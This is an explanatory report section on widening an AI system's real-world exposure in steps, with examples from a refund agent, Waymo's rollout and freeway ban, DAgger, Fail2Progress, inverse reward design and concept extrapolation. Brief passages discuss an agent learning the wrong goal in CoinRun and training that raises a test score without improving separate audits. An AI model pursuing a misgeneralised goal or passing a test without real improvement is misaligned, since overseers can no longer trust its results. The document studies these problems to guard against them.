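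Kalai acknowledges that the developer has to devise a collection of environments from which the real world would be a plausible draw, and that these environments may be too simple. He still expects a broad range of them to catch more problems than one detailed imitation of reality, which offers no guarantee if it is wrong. A failure in any realistic environment would be useful because it would show that the process can produce a harmful model.

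## Widening exposure in steps and correcting what was learned

Kalai's guarantee covers only worlds like those in his collection, so developers eventually have to find out how a system behaves in the real world. They can limit any damage by widening the system's exposure in steps. Each step needs a condition for moving on and a way back if something goes wrong. When the system fails, developers also have to change what it learned.

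### From stored records to general use

Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The table gives one possible sequence of steps, with made-up conditions.

| Step | What the agent does | Condition for moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data | Decides old requests that staff have already settled | Matches experienced staff in 98% of cases | None needed |
| Sandbox | Pays refunds in a copy of the payment system | No payment to a wrong account in 3,000 attempts | Reset the copy |
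| Dry run | Decides today's requests, while staff act on their own decisions | Does as well as on the old requests | Switch the agent off |
| Limited live use | Pays refunds under $50 to 1% of customers | No more errors or complaints than staff over a month | Staff take over and reverse wrong payments |
| General use | Handles all ordinary requests | Monitoring continues | Return to limited use |

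If the agent makes 3,000 attempts without a failure, the calculation used earlier for test conversations gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Much smaller tests can mislead. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a comparison on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500. The shop should also set its conditions for widening exposure before the test, because afterwards it can always find one that the agent happens to meet.

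In a dry run, the requests are real and current, but the staff's decisions stand, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If it drafts a confusing reply, the customer never sees it and can't write back to ask what it meant. Only live use reveals such problems, so it makes sense to start live use with actions that the shop can reverse.

### Waymo's streets and freeways

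Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, widens its service in a similar way. Waymo says it first drives with a specialist in the car, then without one but only for employees, then for members of the public on a waiting list, and finally for anyone with the app. In Houston, the waiting-list stage lasted from February to August 2026 and included more than 100,000 riders. Waymo returns to the first stage when it changes vehicles, so its new Hyundai cars started with specialists on board. Freeways have their own stage. In Dallas, Waymo planned driverless freeway tests as the last step before offering those routes to the public.

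Waymo's safety record on city streets is very good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. The human figure includes an upward correction for crashes not reported to the police. The rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was also 82% lower, without any such correction.

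An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The table compares the two analyses by city, using the IIHS results reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

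| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | Higher than for human drivers |

Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco is its largest in one column and much smaller in the other. Both columns can be accurate, because the IIHS data end in 2024 and include crashes without injuries. The difference still shows how much a safety advantage can depend on the place, the period and the kind of crash.

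Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it says its cars have driven too few miles. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating driverless cars on freeways, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

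Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the company's second halt to freeway rides in 2026. Freeway tests with trained specialists continued (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). The company had thus returned to its first step on freeways, but a regulator required this in California, and the earlier pause had not prevented the need for another.

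### What a good average leaves out

A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything does not appear in a record of injury crashes. Even failures that cause injuries can be hidden by a good average if the situation is rare. Waymo's rates imply about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with 1,023 for human drivers. Suppose a situation arises once in a million miles and the cars injure someone every time. That would add about 271 crashes, for a total of 453, which is still 56% below the human figure.

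Even where the record does apply, it varies by type of crash. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles to judge their effect on deaths separately. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped, and a construction closure changes a road after it has been mapped.

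Most of Waymo's analysis also combines every version of its software, because each version alone would have too little data. The average may therefore hide a recent improvement or a new fault. Waymo decides whether to release each new version by judging it against a separate set of safety requirements, not by the crash record, and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process works.

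Too much caution can also cause harm. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a good argument for keeping the cars on city streets, where their safety advantage is well measured, but a much weaker one for freeways, where Waymo does not yet have enough data to show an advantage. Restricting only freeway driving keeps most of the benefit while limiting the risk.

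### When one mistake leads to another

Showing a system more examples of good behaviour after a failure may not correct it, even if every example is perfect, because an expert seldom gets into the situations that a poor imitator does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and proposed a solution called DAgger (dataset aggregation).

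Suppose a program learns to steer by copying an expert. In situations that the expert encounters, it chooses a different action with probability ε. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The copier's expected total cost then satisfies:

copier's cost ≤ expert's cost + T² × ε

With 100 steps and a 1% error, the extra cost can be up to 100² × 0.01 = 100. The whole task cannot cost more than 100, so the bound is uninformative here. The number of steps is squared because a mistake can occur at any step and spoil all the steps that follow. If the copier errs 1% of the time while on course, and every step after its first mistake also goes wrong, it will make about 37 wrong moves in 100 on average, compared with one if it could return to the course at once.

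DAgger gives the copier practice at returning:

1. The expert performs the task, and the copier learns from the recording.
2. The copier performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new copier.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the copier that does best on fresh attempts.

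The corresponding bound for the best copier is:

DAgger's cost ≤ expert's cost + u × T × ε′ + a term that does not grow with T

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and ε′ = 1%, the main term is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 for plain copying.

The two error rates differ. ε′ is the lowest average error that a single policy could achieve on all the situations the successive copiers reached. Those situations may be harder than the expert's, so a copier with a 1% error rate on the expert's situations might do worse on them. The benefit also depends on whether the expert can recover from a copier's mistake. If one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

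Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game whose track floats in space. With ordinary copying, extra laps from the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data. In a second game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A program trained by ordinary copying often got stuck against obstacles because it had never learned how to get free. DAgger added those situations to the training data.

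The same procedure is harder to use outside a game because a half-trained copier has to be in control. A developer can let the expert take over part of the time, as DAgger allows, or use a simulator. The expert also has to identify the right action in situations that a good driver may never have faced. Keeping all the earlier data gives some protection against forgetting.

### Building practice from a real failure

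A robot can't safely repeat a failure hundreds of times to learn from it. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses single failures to generate practice in simulation. The robot plans with a model that predicts how each action will change the relations between objects, such as which cup is on which table. In one case, the robot put coffee capsules into cups, but its model did not predict that moving a cup would also move the capsule inside it.

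When the result differs from the prediction, the robot rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator is accurate enough and the error came from the model. If they differ, the error came from the gap between simulation and reality, which this method is not designed to correct.

When a prediction is faulty, the software generates 20 new simulated scenes. It keeps the relations that held before the failure, such as capsules inside cups, but varies the objects' positions. It also picks varied actions whose results the model is most uncertain about. The model then trains on what happens in these scenes. The table gives success rates in simulation for organising a table.

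| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Original model, trained on 40,000 simulated actions | 11% |
| 2,000 more examples of the general kind | 16% |
| Making a new plan after each failure | 24% |
| Random variation of the scene, with the action unchanged | 48% |
| Trial-and-error search for suitable scenes and actions | 53% |
| Fail2Progress | 86% |

The choice of examples mattered more than their number, since 2,000 general examples helped far less than 20 chosen ones. The 48% figure is from the comparison with domain randomisation, but that version did not vary the actions, which probably made it perform worse. Trial-and-error search is a slightly stronger baseline, but it still did much worse than the full method.

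On a real robot, Fail2Progress succeeded about 80% of the time, with 10 trials for each number of objects. Its success rate fell when the researchers added noise to the robot's view of the scene, because the simulator then matched reality less well. The method also assumes that the developer has listed all the relevant relations beforehand. If an object slips because it is wet, and the list doesn't cover wetness, the robot may notice the failure but have no way to represent its cause. Huang and colleagues leave continuous use over several days to future work. That would be a harder test, since training as they did, with 200 passes through 20 similar scenes, could cause forgetting.

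### Revising the goal

DAgger relies on an expert who knows the right action, and Fail2Progress relies on a goal that is already correct. Neither method is enough if the developer wrote a reward that made sense only in the restricted setting.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as a complete description. The evidence comes from the setting the designer had in mind. In simplified form, the method assumes:

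chance of writing reward r, if the true reward is r\* ∝ exp(β × score under r\* of the behaviour that r produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how reliably the designer picks a reward that works well in training. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later meets lava, which the designer never considered. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the stated reward gives lava a value of zero. A path through two squares of lava takes 6 steps and scores −6, while the path around it takes 10 steps and scores −10. A robot that maximizes the stated reward will walk through the lava.

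The training world had no lava, so lava's value could not have affected any behaviour there. The stated reward therefore gives no evidence about what lava is worth, and every value remains as plausible as before. If a square of lava might be worth +1, 0 or −20, the direct path might score −4, −6 or −46. A robot that judges each path by its worst plausible score takes the detour.

The same caution would make the robot avoid a harmless bridge if it had never seen one. The robot also has to detect that lava is new, which it can't do if its sensors register both lava and dirt as "ground". The method addresses only badly specified rewards, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it.

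Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, proposed a broader approach called concept extrapolation. A concept learned in a narrow setting may combine several features that always occurred together there. In a wider world those features can occur separately, which Armstrong calls splintering. The system should detect this, work out the different ways of extending the concept, and then act cautiously or ask a person.

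For example, the program that identifies damaged parcels could learn two rules instead of one. Both would fit the labelled photographs but disagree as often as possible on unlabelled photographs from a new warehouse. One might rely on stickers and the other on dents. They would then disagree about a parcel with a sticker and no dent, and a person could say whether it was damaged. The person would supply the information needed to choose between the rules, which, as argued earlier, the training data cannot provide.

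Sometimes the system can act well without asking. In CoinRun, an agent unsure whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level can collect the coin on its way to the end. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Armstrong and colleagues reported that an agent based on concept extrapolation solved the CoinRun problem without any new reward information.

That example is easy in one respect, because everyone agrees that the coin was the goal. People may have no settled answer when the features that usually define a more important concept no longer occur together. For example, if someone could copy a human mind into software, it is unclear whether deleting the copy would count as killing a person. A system that detects the ambiguity can avoid acting on a guess, but somebody still has to decide what the concept should now include.

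### Testing a corrected system

Once developers have corrected a failure by training on it, success on that case no longer shows whether the system has learned anything general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The test can lose its independence even if nobody trains on it, because developers may use its scores to choose a model. Suppose a developer tries 20 corrections, and all 20 resulting models would succeed in 80% of real cases. On a test with 100 cases, the best of them will score about 87% by chance. If the developer picks that model and reports its score, the report will overstate its success rate by about 7 percentage points.

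The usual protection is to set some cases aside and use them only once, for the final check. When failures are rare, this leaves few cases for either training or testing. Suppose a car company has recordings of 10 construction closures that confused its cars. If it trains on all 10, it has none left for an independent test. If it trains on five and the corrected software handles the other five perfectly, the true failure rate on such closures could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Simulated variations can supply more cases, but if the same generator made the training scenes, its errors will be present in both training and testing.

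DAgger suggests using the same cases for testing and then for training, which is more efficient. Each round produces situations that the current copier has never trained on, so the developer can score the copier on them before adding them to the training data. Deployment simulation can do the same with new conversations. Each case is a fair test only of the version that existed before the correction, so the corrected version needs new cases.
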